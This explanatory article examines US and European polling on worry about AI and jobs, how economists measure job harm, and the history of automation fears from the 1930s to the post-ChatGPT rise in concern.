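# Public worry about AI before its harms were visible: polls, media interviews and jobs

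## How polls measure worry about AI and how economists measure harm to jobs

Job loss is one of the most prominent worries about artificial intelligence (AI) in North America and Europe. Pollsters track this worry by asking people how they feel and what they expect, while economists look for actual harm in figures on employment, hiring, unemployment and pay. In the United States the two kinds of evidence have not matched, and much of the debate about AI and work is over whether people saw trouble early or feared something that had not arrived.

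By autumn 2026 there was a wide gap between worry about AI and measured harm to jobs. In a Pew Research Center survey, half of American adults said they were very concerned about AI's role in the economy. *Concern about finding a job is spiking* (Brown and Rothschild, 2026) compares that figure with new claims for unemployment benefit, which had stayed below 200,000 a week for a month. Such a run has been rare since the 1960s, when the American workforce was about half its present size.

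The question explains part of this puzzle, since a person can be very concerned about AI's role in the economy because of electricity bills, a stock market bubble or the power of a few companies, without thinking about jobs. Timing explains another part, since someone who expects AI to destroy jobs in the 2030s has no reason to be reassured by a month with few unemployment claims. That person has anticipatory concern, or worry about a harm that they have not suffered and that statistics do not yet show. A realised effect, by contrast, is a change in employment, hiring, unemployment or wages that somebody has measured and can link to AI.

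### What pollsters ask

In its longest-running question on AI, Pew asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In the June 2026 results, 52% were more concerned, 9% more excited and 37% equally both (Pew Research Center, 2026). The question does not mention jobs. The 52% includes both a parent who dislikes chatbots in schools and a translator who fears for her income, but it leaves out someone with strong fears and equally strong hopes.

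Small changes in wording can shift these poll results a lot. In September 2026, International Business Times' *Americans Are Mostly Fearful, Not Excited, By AI Development, New Poll Shows* (2026) put the share of Americans more fearful than excited at 90%. That is 38 points above Pew's figure from three months earlier, but it doesn't show that worry rose that much, because Pew asked about concern over AI's use in daily life and the newer poll asked about fear of its rapid development. Leaving out a middle option would also raise the figure, though adding everyone in Pew's middle group (37%) to the worried side would still bring the total only to 89%. A result so far from the others deserves little weight until we know the exact question and how the pollster found the respondents.

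Pew asks a tracking question, one repeated in the same words so that answers can be compared over time. The exception is 2021, when Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and first explained that they learn tasks humans typically do. The share more concerned than excited was 37% that year and 38% in 2022, after the wording changed. The new wording probably had little effect on the answers, although a shift in opinion in the opposite direction could have hidden a larger one.

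For jobs, Pew asks people whether AI will lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference in the United States over the next 20 years. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, put the share expecting fewer jobs at 71%. This is a forecast, which may not match how people feel. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of surveys mainly from the United States and Britain, warn that what people think about something differs from how they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into what they do. The forecast also runs to 2046, so statistics from 2026 can't prove it wrong, and an answer of "fewer jobs" could mean a loss of a hundred thousand jobs or fifty million.

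Far fewer people report worry for themselves, such as expecting to lose their own job to AI, than worry for society, such as expecting the country to lose jobs. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that the polling company Gallup found 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. In an earlier Gallup poll, from February 2026, 18% of workers thought technology was likely to eliminate their job within five years, up from 15% in 2025, according to LatestLY. Sanders (2026), who covered the same poll for the Associated Press, also described rising alarm.

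The gap between 71% and 18% doesn't measure worry about other people, because the two questions differ in too many other ways. Pew surveyed all adults about the next 20 years, while Gallup surveyed workers about the next five. The obsolescence question, which Gallup also included in its Work and Education poll of August 2023, is about technology in general, so the 27% can include a warehouse worker who sees robots arriving but hasn't thought about AI. Pew made a closer comparison possible in February 2026, when it asked about AI's impact on society and on the respondent over the same 20 years. Pew Research Center's *Americans predict AI’s impact on society, them will be more negative* reports more negative than positive answers for both, but the question covers every kind of impact, not only jobs.

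The broad pattern is still real, and Dreksler and colleagues found it across countries. A minority feared for their own jobs, while people in general thought AI more likely to raise unemployment than to lower it. These beliefs are consistent. If everyone in a country expects AI to reduce the number of jobs, no worker expects to lose their own, and AI then removes one job in ten, the prediction about the country is correct and so are nine in ten workers' predictions about their own jobs.

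People may say they are concerned about AI when a poll asks about it, but not raise it themselves. In July 2026 the Pew Research Center (2026) asked half its sample, 1,793 people, an open question about which one issue they would most like to hear candidates for Congress talk about. Two per cent named technology or AI, and 1% named jobs. Pew asked the other 1,761 people how concerned they were about each of several economic issues, and 49% were very concerned about AI's role in the economy.

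Both numbers are sound, but they come from different kinds of question. The 49% comes from a question that let people say they were very concerned about every item on a list, and more people said so about housing, food and the cost of health care. The 2% comes from an open question that allowed one answer, and 27% of people gave none. Offering a list also affects what people choose. When Pew gave the second half of its respondents a fixed set of issues for candidates to discuss, 47% picked the economy, compared with 27% who named an economic issue unaided. AI was not on that list. The 2% is a good reason not to treat AI as a leading concern of voters in mid-2026, but it is a poor measure of whether people worry about AI, because few people would use their only answer on something they expect to hurt them in ten years' time.

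### Who answers, and how precisely

Pew's June survey had 3,488 respondents and a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points at the 95% confidence level. It found that 52% were more concerned than excited, so the share among all adults could be anywhere from about 50% to 54%. A change between two surveys of that precision has a wider margin, about 2.5 points (the square root of 1.8² + 1.8²). The rise in concern from 50% in 2025 to 52% in 2026 could therefore be chance, but the rise in the share expecting fewer jobs, from 64% in 2024 to 71%, almost certainly is not. When Pew asks only half a sample a question, as it did in July about AI's role in the economy, a single result also has a margin of about 2.5 points.

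These margins cover only random sampling error, not the effects of question wording or of how the pollster finds and interviews people. Pew uses a standing panel, the American Trends Panel, which it recruits by random sampling. Many commercial pollsters use volunteers who sign up on websites, and a margin of error for such a sample depends on stronger assumptions. Until June 2024, all of Pew's panel members answered online, and Pew provided tablets to those who had no internet at home. Since then, some have answered by telephone.

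Whether people answer by telephone or online may affect any figure that depends on the word "very". In late July 2020, when Pew was asking about Congress in separate telephone and online polls, 29% of people had a very unfavourable opinion by telephone and 17% did online. Only some of the panel now answers by telephone, so the effect on Pew's AI figures is probably small. The difference is still a good reason not to treat a gap between one firm's telephone poll and another's online poll as a trend.

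### Unemployment, layoffs, hiring and pay

Official figures need to be read just as carefully. The standard US source is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), a monthly report based on two surveys. The household survey provides the unemployment rate, and the employer survey provides the number of jobs on payrolls, along with hours and earnings.

People without a job generally count as unemployed only if they looked for one in the previous four weeks and could start work. In November 2026, some 6.9 million Americans were unemployed by this definition. Another 5.5 million wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed. The unemployment rate can therefore fall because people stop looking. Something like this happened over the preceding year, when the rate fell from 4.5% to 4.0% even though 123,000 fewer people were in work, as the labour force shrank by about a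 million. In the employer survey, payrolls grew by an average of 67,000 a month over the 12 months to October. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, collected reactions that ranged from celebration to alarm. One economist called the report "awesomely strong" because nearly everyone who wanted work, he or she reasoned, already had it. These totals don't show whether AI caused any of the changes, and retirement and immigration also affect the size of the labour force.

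Economists use new claims for unemployment benefits as a proxy for layoffs, but these claims don't count people who were never hired, such as graduates who can't find a first job. ABC News' *US unemployment claims tumble to 181,000, lowest since 1969* (2026) describes a "low-hire, low-fire" market, in which companies keep their staff but hire few new people, and young people struggle to find work. If AI harmed employment mainly by making employers slower to hire, benefit claims would barely reflect it. Very low claims are therefore good evidence against a wave of AI layoffs but weak evidence against a freeze on junior hiring.

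Pay data can also show harm that headcounts do not. Average hourly earnings rose by 3.0% in the year to November 2026, while Rainey puts inflation over roughly the same period at 3.7%, so average hourly pay bought less than it had a year earlier. But the average also depends on who is employed, so if firms stopped hiring lower-paid junior staff, it would rise even if nobody got a raise.

Researchers can also ask workers what has happened to them. Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) describes a nationally representative poll of 1,250 employed adults. Its headline contrasts predictions of mass job loss with a figure of about 3% of workers. The poll also found that 6% had landed roles that AI created and 9% had won promotions linked to AI between 2023 and 2026. Such answers provide information that no official series records, but a poll of employed people leaves out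 anyone who lost a job and has not found another. Workers may also not know why they lost a job, or may blame AI for a job cut it did not cause.

### Exposure scores and a worked comparison

To test whether AI caused a fall in employment, economists usually begin by sorting occupations by AI exposure, a score for the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or is being used to do. To score what AI could do, they take a list of each occupation's tasks, such as the US Department of Labor's O*NET database, and have experts or an AI model rate each task. If an occupation has ten equally important tasks and AI can do six of them, its score is 0.6. Scores of actual use come from records of what people do with AI systems. They can rank occupations differently because people don't yet use AI for many of the tasks it could do.

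The score helps identify which jobs to examine, but a high score does not predict job loss. If accountants can do six in ten of their tasks faster, they may serve more clients at a lower price, and their firm may then want more accountants.

The commonest way of looking is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change over the same period in a group thought to be unaffected. Call employment in exposed jobs 100 before AI spread, and employment in all other jobs 100 as well. Some years later the exposed jobs stand at 94 and the others at 104. The calculation is

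(94 − 100) − (104 − 100) = −6 − 4 = −10.

Employment in the exposed jobs fell by 6%, while employment in the other jobs grew by 4%. The 10-point gap between them therefore doesn't mean that 10% of the exposed jobs disappeared.

Attributing the gap to AI depends mainly on the assumption that the exposed jobs would also have reached 104 without AI. Nobody can observe this, so researchers check whether the two groups moved together in earlier years. If the exposed jobs had already been falling behind by 3 points over a period of the same length, only 7 points of the gap could be due to AI.

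To attribute harm to jobs to AI, economists must assume that nothing else hit the jobs exposed to AI harder at the same time. The timing makes this doubtful. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, during a steep rise in US interest rates and soon after a hiring boom at technology companies. Both could reduce the hiring of programmers even without AI.

The comparison group must also be unaffected by AI, which is doubtful when workers can move between occupations. Suppose that both groups would have reached 102 without AI, and that people who could not get exposed jobs took unexposed ones instead. If AI lowered the exposed group by 8 points and raised the other by 2, the formula still gives 10, although the exposed group lost only 8. Because workers can move, a gap can also open between two groups of occupations without any rise in national unemployment.

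### Three dates

Whether worry came first depends on when opinion moved, when an effect on jobs began, and when researchers published that effect or the public noticed it in some other way. If employers began to cut junior hiring in March, concern jumped in the polls in June, and the first study of the cuts appeared the following summer, then concern rose three months after the harm began but a year before the evidence was published. Worry is "before harm" only if opinion moved before the effect began. "Before visible harm" is a weaker claim, which requires only that opinion moved before people could see the damage through their own experience, official figures or well-reported events. In the example, even the weaker claim might fail for some people, since a graduate with forty rejections by June could tell without a study that something had changed.

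These dates are all approximate. The share of people who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% at the start of August 2023. Pew did not ask the question in between, so the rise could have come at any point in those seven-plus months. Economists date the start of an effect in retrospect, using figures that arrive late and are then revised. By early December 2026, for example, the Bureau of Labor Statistics had cut its estimate of September's job growth from 60,000 to 3,000. An effect can also be too small for some time to distinguish from ordinary noise in the data, so harm to jobs could have begun before economists could measure it.

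The dates can also differ between groups. McClain and Park report that among Americans aged 30 and over, concern about AI rose mainly in the first two years after 2021, while among adults under 30 it was still rising in 2026. Worry could have come before harm for a 50-year-old manager and after it for a 23-year-old looking for a first job.

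## Fear of machines taking jobs, from the 1930s to 2021

### Keynes and the machine scare between the wars

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the British economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that his readers would soon hear a great deal about "technological unemployment". He defined it as the unemployment that results when people find ways of saving labour faster than they find new uses for it. By this definition, a loom that halves the number of weavers a mill needs causes no lasting unemployment if other work appears quickly enough, and Keynes thought it would. He called the problem "only a temporary phase of maladjustment" and predicted that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher within a century. He dreaded instead the leisure that would follow, and suggested a fifteen-hour week to spread the remaining work around. Average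 income in the United States has since risen by an amount within his range, but the fifteen-hour week has not become the norm.

Keynes wrote after the world depression had begun, when his readers could already see unemployment around them, but the fear of machines taking jobs was older. History News Network's *The Future of Work, a History* quotes a New York Times reporter of the 1920s who suspected machines of driving men out of the factories, at a time when only 4.2% of American workers were unemployed. For the country as a whole, this was worry in advance of harm. Factory workers had better grounds for it, since The New Republic's *Labor Response to Machines* (1927) put the number of factory operatives about 10% below its 1919 level. Keynes's figure for American factory output per head, which was 40% higher in 1925 than in 1919, helps to explain the fall. The years do not quite match,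 but 10% fewer workers each making 40% more would produce about a quarter more goods (0.9 × 1.4 = 1.26). Factories could therefore grow while cutting workers, and jobs elsewhere kept the national unemployment rate low.

The Depression had put about a quarter of the American labour force out of work by 1933, and many people blamed machines. *Inventing ourselves out of jobs?* (Bix, 2000) follows the debate over this between government, unions and business from 1929 to 1981. Economists now mostly blame a collapse in spending. Their view is supported by the fact that wartime orders brought unemployment below 2% by 1944 while the machines stayed in use. It is unknown how many people feared machines before the crash, because Gallup, the main American polling company, was not founded until October 1935 (Gallup, *Gloomy Outlook During the Great Depression*, 2019).

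### The automation debate of the 1960s

American unemployment rose slowly from about 3% after the Korean War, and in each later boom it stayed higher than in the one before. During the same years, offices and factories began using computers. In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum that connected the two trends. Its signatories included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal, the civil rights organiser Bayard Rustin and James Boggs, a car worker from Detroit. The three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the committee's word for computers combined with self-regulating machines. The committee argued that cybernation would give the country almost unlimited productive capacity while needing less and less human labour.

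As evidence, the committee noted that output per hour had grown by more than 3.5% a year from 1961 to 1963, faster than its historical average. Unemployment had not fallen below 5.5% so far that decade, and was about 15% among teenagers and 30% among Black teenagers. The committee also thought the official count of 4 million unemployed was too low because it left out people who had given up looking. It put the true number who wanted work at over 8 million. It concluded that, since jobs could no longer distribute income, the government should guarantee every family an adequate income as a right.

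The harm in these figures was real and visible, but its cause was doubtful, since high unemployment and fast productivity growth can also occur together when output per worker rises normally and spending fails to keep up. Congress set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress to investigate. The New York Review of Books described the commission as appointed "to exorcise the specter of technological unemployment". The commission's report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), explained that for unemployment to stay level, output has to grow about as fast as productivity and the labour force combined, less any fall in average working hours. If output per hour rises by 3% a year, the labour force grows by 1.5% and hours fall by 0.5%, output must grow by 4%. Slower growth adds to unemployment, even when technology is advancing at a normal pace.

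Output grew by 5.2% a year from 1947 to 1953 but by only 2.4% a year from 1953 to 1960, and unemployment rose. After 1960 output growth recovered to just over 4.5% a year, and the unemployment rate fell from 5.6% to 4.1% by the end of 1965. This recovery came close to testing the two explanations. If machines had made millions of people unemployable, tax cuts and extra spending should mostly have pushed up prices, but employers hired. Unemployment was around 5% when Johnson signed the law creating the commission in August 1964, according to Conversable Economist (2014), and 3.8% when the commission reported in February 1966. By then, rising military spending on Vietnam was also adding to demand.

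The commission found that technological change had sped up somewhat, but with no sharp break. Output per hour in the private economy had grown by about 2% a year in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War and by 3.2% a year from 1947 to 1965. Excluding farming, the later figure was 2.5%. In a passage quoted in the encyclopedia article *The Triple Revolution*, the sociologist Daniel Bell, who sat on the commission, later called the cybernetic revolution "illusory" because the spectacular jumps in productivity never came. The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020) also faults the alarmists for expecting too much of the machines too soon, but adds that they were partly right.

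The commission did not dismiss the fear. It wrote that "technology eliminates jobs, not work", but the people who lost their jobs did not always get the new work. In his introduction, the chairman, Howard Bowen, pointed out that coal-mining employment had fallen by 46% between 1947 and 1954, and called Appalachia evidence of the country's failure to cope. The commission rejected the Triple Revolution committee's diagnosis but still recommended an income floor for families and public jobs for people who could not find work. Five members of the commission, three of them union leaders, complained that the report lacked urgency.

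It is less clear how far ordinary Americans shared the alarm. McGee's *Confronting Automation* describes an "automation panic" that gripped both the press and the public. But when the pollster Louis Harris asked in 1965 whether people felt threatened by automation at work, only 8% said yes and more than three in four said it would make no difference, according to Marist Poll's *Time Machine*. These answers suggest that most people didn't expect automation to take their own jobs, though unemployment had already started to fall by then. The poll doesn't rule out widespread worry about society, because the question was about people's own work.

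The worry came back with the microprocessor. *The future of work* (1982), in the government's Monthly Labor Review, described an intense debate over reprogrammable factory machinery. In an Opinion Research Corporation poll that year, during a deep recession, 54% of people said wider use of robots and automation would reduce employment in the long run, and 68% said they would resist more automation in their own workplaces, according to Bowman and O'Neil. By 2000, over a third more Americans had jobs than in 1982. Factory employment was about the same in both years, but it fell by about a third between 2000 and 2010.

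### The 47% estimate

In 2013 two researchers at Oxford University, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, gave the fear a number. In *The Future of Employment*, they estimated that 47% of American jobs were in occupations at high risk of computerisation. They got there in four steps:

1. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they chose 70 occupations they felt confident about. They labelled each one 1 if computers could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if not.
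2. They described every occupation by nine scores from the O*NET database. The scores covered things that machines did badly, such as finger dexterity, originality, persuasion and caring for others.
3. They trained a statistical model on the 70 labelled occupations and used it to give each of 702 occupations a probability of being automatable.
4. They added up everyone employed in occupations with a probability above 0.7.

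If three occupations have 100 workers each and probabilities of 0.9, 0.75 and 0.5, the last step of Frey and Osborne's method counts all 200 workers in the first two as at high risk, or 67% of the total. Each probability is the estimated chance that machines could do the work at all, so the result is not a prediction that 200 people will lose their jobs. Whether an employer buys the machine depends on its price, wages, the law and what customers will accept. Frey and Osborne did not try to estimate how many jobs employers would automate, and they were vague about timing, suggesting perhaps a decade or two.

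Many readers took the number as a forecast anyway. In the foreword to a joint survey, Northeastern University and Gallup warned that up to half of all US jobs "will disappear within the next 20 years", attributing this only to "some forecasts". *I Object, Your Honor* (2017), from the technology think tank ITIF, criticized Pew for citing the 47% without its time span, but then itself described the study as claiming that 47% of jobs "will be automated".

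A more serious objection is that the method treats everyone in an occupation as doing the same work. Some bookkeepers enter figures all day, while others spend half the week advising clients. *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), by Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn, instead estimated automatability from the tasks that individual workers reported in a survey. With the same 70% threshold, it put 9% of American jobs at high risk. The consulting firm McKinsey, whose figures the Aspen Institute cites, estimated that existing technology could fully automate fewer than 5% of jobs but could automate part of 91% of them. The estimates of under 5%, 9%, 47% and 91% differed partly because "automatable" could refer to a whole job, most of one or any part of it.

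American employers had about 15 million more people on their payrolls in early 2020 than in 2013, and unemployment had halved to about 3.5%. This is strong evidence against the popular reading of Frey and Osborne, that nearly half of all jobs would soon disappear. It is weak evidence about whether they judged the technology correctly, because a machine can be capable of doing a job for years before anyone installs it.

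### What people told pollsters before ChatGPT

Surveys in these years found that people were very worried for society but much less worried for themselves. In a 2015 Monmouth University poll, about seven in ten Americans said that machines able to think for themselves would hurt jobs and the economy. Pew surveyed 4,135 adults in May 2017 for *Automation in Everyday Life* (2017), and found that 72% were worried and 33% enthusiastic about a future in which robots and computers can do many human jobs (Anderson 2017). The figures add up to more than 100% because people could feel both.

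In the same survey, Pew Research Center (2017) found that 85% of respondents had heard of the idea that machines might do many human jobs, and 77% thought it realistic. About three in ten workers saw their own job as at risk, and only 6% of respondents said that automation at work had already affected them, according to The Robot Report's reprint of the findings. The gap between the 72% who were worried and the 6% already affected is strong evidence of anticipatory concern. ITIF objected that Pew's questions were leading, and the objection has some merit. People who have just been asked to picture machines doing many human jobs may express a worry they seldom feel otherwise. But leading questions can't easily explain why the same people worried so much less about their own jobs.

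Other pollsters found the same thing. In a 2017 survey by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 57% were fairly confident that automation would replace nobody in their household within ten years, while 19% thought it very or extremely likely that someone would lose a job to technology. AP-NORC (2020) also found that 40% of workers who had automation in their own workplace thought it good for the American workforce, against 24% of other workers. Familiarity may have calmed these workers, but it is just as likely that the people automation had hurt no longer worked there.

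The best evidence on change over time comes from Gallup, which asks workers whether they worry about various things happening to them in the near future. Gallup's *Work and Education* (2023) gives the full series, and setting worry about obsolescence beside worry about ordinary layoffs is useful:

| August of | Job becoming obsolete because of technology | Being laid off |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 13% | 19% |
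| 2018 | 15% | 18% |
| 2019 | 17% | 15% |
| 2020 | not asked | 27% |
| 2021 | 15% | 18% |

The 2017 wording was slightly different ("obsolete or unnecessary"), and Gallup's margin of error for workers was 5 points in 2023. If the margin was similar in earlier years, the middle column shows no clear change over that period. The figure rose to 22% by 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Worry about layoffs, by contrast, had doubled from 15% in August 2008 to 31% a year later, as the financial crisis hit, and it jumped again in the summer of 2020, during the pandemic. Workers' fears for their own jobs rose much more during widespread layoffs than during years of headlines about robots.

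Worry also differed by class. In 2021, 8% of workers with college degrees worried that technology would make their jobs obsolete, compared with roughly a quarter of those without, according to Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Technology Making Their Jobs Obsolete* (2023). At the time, most people still associated automation with warehouses and assembly lines.

Other surveys also show no steady rise in worry. Ipsos' *Americans Getting Less Concerned, More Upbeat About Automation* reports that the share of workers worried about losing their job to automation fell by 9 points between 2017 and 2018, to 26%. Morning Consult's *Americans Are Warming Up to Automation* later found that 25% expected automation to increase job opportunities, up from 20% in May 2018. These findings rest on relatively few surveys. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) gathered 251 studies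 of attitudes to AI published since 2011, and more than half dated from 2023 or 2024.

### Thirty years of newspaper coverage

Newspapers can partly fill the gap in the polls. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Fast and Horvitz searched more than 3 million New York Times articles published since January 1986 and found over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". They paid three online workers to rate each paragraph from pessimistic to optimistic about AI and mark which hopes and concerns it expressed, from a list that included AI making work easier and AI displacing workers.

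Times coverage of AI fell to a low in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. Over the whole period, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. But the share of AI articles expressing fear of losing control of the technology more than tripled from its 1980s level. Hopes for AI in health care grew. In the last years of the study, up to 2016, worry about AI's effect on work, including lost jobs, rose sharply, while hopes for AI's effect on work became less common.

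The individual labels are rough. Fast and Horvitz counted a concern as present if just one of the three workers ticked it. When they checked this rule on military uses of AI, about one in five of the flagged paragraphs did not express the concern. Such errors are more likely to hide a trend than create one, unless they became more common over time. Some of the counts are also small, with 231 mentions of losing control in thirty years.

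A larger problem is that journalists' worries may differ from the public's. Fast and Horvitz found a similar rise in fear of losing control on the discussion site Reddit between 2010 and 2015, but they did not check this for jobs. Their search terms also miss much of the earlier fear about machines and jobs. In a separate look at article summaries from 1956 to 1986, they found the first worry about AI and jobs in the early 1980s, but the same newspaper had carried alarm about machines and jobs in the 1920s, and in the 1960s people who feared for jobs wrote of "automation" or "cybernation".

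### Were the fears wrong?

On one reading of this history, people keep overestimating the threat to employment because they can name the jobs that a machine will replace but not the ones that will appear later. Susan Houseman, an economist at the Upjohn Institute, argued in Marketplace's *Thanks to AI, more U.S. workers worry that technology threatens their jobs* that technology is always displacing some people and that the economy is continually creating new kinds of work. The national record supports her view. None of the scares described here ended in permanent mass unemployment, and the two worst bouts of joblessness, in the 1930s and around 1982, eased when spending recovered.

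That record consists of national averages, though, which can stay strong while particular people and places do badly. *Is This Time Different?*, from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, credits machines with enormous growth and new employment, but also describes painful transitions for the workers they displaced. The coal towns of the 1950s are one example, although the 46% fall in mining jobs doesn't separate the effect of machines from that of customers switching to oil and gas.

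The effect of industrial robots on jobs is better measured. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo divided the United States into 722 local labour markets and compared how employment and wages changed between 1990 and 2007 in places with many workers in industries that were adopting robots quickly, above all car-making, and in places with few. They predicted each area's exposure to robots from how fast the same industries had adopted them in Europe, because a local car plant might buy robots when it was already in trouble, and its job losses could then be wrongly attributed to the robots. They also allowed for competition from Chinese imports, which hit many of the same factory towns.

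They estimated that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. Over the period this came to roughly 400,000 lost jobs. About 146 million people were employed in 2007, so the loss was fewer than three jobs in every thousand, too few to notice in a national unemployment rate then below 5%. The losses were concentrated in places such as the car-making towns around Detroit, where they were obvious, and where someone who told a pollster in 1990 that robots would take local jobs would have been right.

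Robots need not reduce total employment, however. Germany had many more robots per worker than the United States, but Wolfgang Dauth, Sebastian Findeisen, Jens Suedekum and colleagues, in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), found that new service jobs in Germany made up for the lost factory jobs. Many German factory workers stayed with the same employer, sometimes in a different role. Manufacturers adjusted largely by hiring fewer young people, which layoff counts do not capture.

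## The jump in concern after ChatGPT, 2022 to 2023

Concern about AI in the United States rose faster between December 2022 and August 2023 than in any other period Pew has measured. ChatGPT had just come out, unemployment was below 4%, and official figures showed no job losses that anyone could attribute to AI. These months are the best example of worry preceding measured harm to jobs, but only if people were worried about jobs, which is harder to establish than the rise in concern.

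The dates of Pew's three surveys come from Pew Research Center (2023), the size of the first sample from Retail Customer Experience's *Americans more concerned than excited about AI tech* (2022) and the results by age from McClain and Park:

| | 1–7 Nov 2021 | 12–18 Dec 2022 | 31 July–6 Aug 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults surveyed | 10,260 | 11,004 | 11,201 |
| More concerned than excited | 37% | 38% | 52% |
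| Equally concerned and excited | 45% | 46% | 36% |
| More excited than concerned | 18% | 15% | 10% |
| More concerned, ages 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% |
| More concerned, ages 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% |
| More concerned, ages 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% |
| More concerned, ages 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% |

Samples of this size have a margin of error of one or two points, so concern barely changed in the thirteen months to December 2022. It then rose by 14 points in less than eight months. The middle group shrank by ten points and the mainly excited group by five, so on balance about two thirds of the rise came from the middle group.

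Concern rose in every age group, by 13 or 14 points among people under 50 and by 16 points among those over 50. Most Americans over 65 have retired, so fear for their own jobs can't explain the rise among them.

More people had also heard about AI. The share who had heard or read a lot about it rose from 26% to 33%, and the share who had heard nothing fell from 15% to 10%. But greater awareness doesn't explain the rise in concern by itself. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* shows that in December 2022 people who had heard a lot were less concerned (31%) than people who had heard a little (39%). If concern within each group had stayed at its December level, the national figure would have been about 37%. Concern rose by 16 points among people who had heard a lot and by 19 points among those who had heard a little. Either people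 were hearing different things about AI or they had begun to react differently to what they heard.

People can be concerned about AI without opposing its development. Jones (2024), in *Support for AI Development*, describes a weekly survey that asked Americans from 2020 to April 2022 how far they opposed or supported developing AI, on a scale from 1 to 7. In 82 weeks the average never fell below the midpoint of 4, and in April 2022 it was 4.48. Jones stopped the survey before ChatGPT and began a daily one in April 2024, so the data don't cover the period around ChatGPT's release. In the first 30 days of the new survey, average support was the equivalent of 4.99 on the old scale. The wording had changed, and people tend to agree with statements pollsters give them, so the higher figure doesn't show that support grew, but it gives no sign that support had collapsed either.

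### Graduates and their own jobs

Gallup's tracking question about obsolescence measures fear about work more directly than Pew's question about mood. The share of workers worried about obsolescence rose from 15% to 22% between August 2021 and August 2023. Gallup attributed almost all of the rise to college graduates, among whom the share rose from 8% to 20%. Among workers without a degree, it was virtually unchanged at 24%.

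Gallup (2023) interviewed only 491 workers, 239 of them graduates. If the 2021 sample was similar, the margin of error on the change among graduates is about seven points, so a rise of 12 points is very unlikely to be chance. That rise accounts for most, but not all, of the national rise. Graduates made up 40% of workers in the weighted sample, so they added only about 5 points to the total (0.4 × 12 = 4.8). NYSSCPA's *Fear of Becoming Obsolete Gripping Many Workers* (2023) gives a 2021 figure of 22% for workers without degrees. A rise of two points among them would add another 1.2, and rounding could account for the rest.

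Worry rose most among graduates, probably because the new tools could do their work. Unlike warehouse robots, ChatGPT could draft letters, summarise documents and write computer code. In *Which U.S. Workers Are More Exposed to AI on Their Jobs?* (2023), Pew Research Center estimated that 27% of workers with at least a bachelor's degree were in the jobs most exposed to AI, compared with 12% of those with only a high school diploma.

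Of the six job worries that Gallup tracks, only the one about technology rose significantly, which suggests that workers had not become more afraid for their jobs in general. The share worried about being laid off went from 18% to 20%, which could be chance. In 2023, more graduates also worried about becoming obsolete (20%) than about being laid off (14%), while the shares were similar among workers with a high school education or less (32% and 29%). Someone who fears obsolescence but not a layoff is probably thinking about what their skills will be worth rather than about their employer's finances.

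Some of the evidence fits this explanation less well. Worry rose more among workers with household incomes below $100,000 than among richer ones, reaching 27% against 17% by 2023, according to HR Dive. Yet the most exposed jobs paid an average of $33 an hour in 2022, and the least exposed $20. In a Pew survey in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, 32% of workers in information and technology expected AI to help them personally more than it hurt them, and only 11% expected the reverse, though they had time to change their minds before Gallup called the following August. Graduates may also have read more about AI, and Gallup's figures don't separate people who had tried a chatbot from people who had only heard of one. But people can judge what a tool can do from a newspaper article, so graduates' extra reading could be part of this explanation as easily as an alternative to it.

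In Gallup's 2023 poll, 28% of workers aged 18 to 34 worried about becoming obsolete, up from 17% in 2021, compared with 14% of those aged 55 and over. Pew found the opposite age pattern when it asked about AI in daily life, with older Americans the most concerned.

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, found in July 2023 that 52% of employed adults were concerned about AI replacing them in their job, more than twice the 22% Gallup found the following month. The two polls asked different questions. MITRE asked about concern and set no time limit, while Gallup asked about worry and the near future. Only Gallup had asked the same question before ChatGPT, so only its results can be used to measure a rise in job worry.

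### Switzerland and Britain

Opinion also turned against AI in Switzerland. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, surveyed 1,514 people in January and February 2022 and 1,488 in July and August 2023. A polling firm filled quotas for age, gender and language region and weighted the results to match the adult population. Respondents first read a definition of AI that covered existing systems, such as Siri and face recognition, and excluded the thinking machines of science fiction films. They then rated how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make each of seven decisions:

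- identifying fake news on a social network
- setting an insurance premium
- granting a loan
- diagnosing a patient
- choosing someone for a job interview
- stopping a patient's therapy
- releasing a prisoner

Across all seven decisions, the share of answers that called AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 24% to 30%, and the share that called it definitely acceptable fell from 13% to 10%. The share that wanted only a human to decide, with no AI involved, rose from 18% to 26%. Average acceptance fell significantly for four or five of the seven decisions (Baumann and colleagues give both numbers). ChatGPT had little to do with any of these decisions, such as setting insurance premiums or releasing prisoners, so people seem to have become warier of AI as a whole after seeing or hearing about one new kind of it. By the second survey, 96% had heard of ChatGPT and 45% had tried it.

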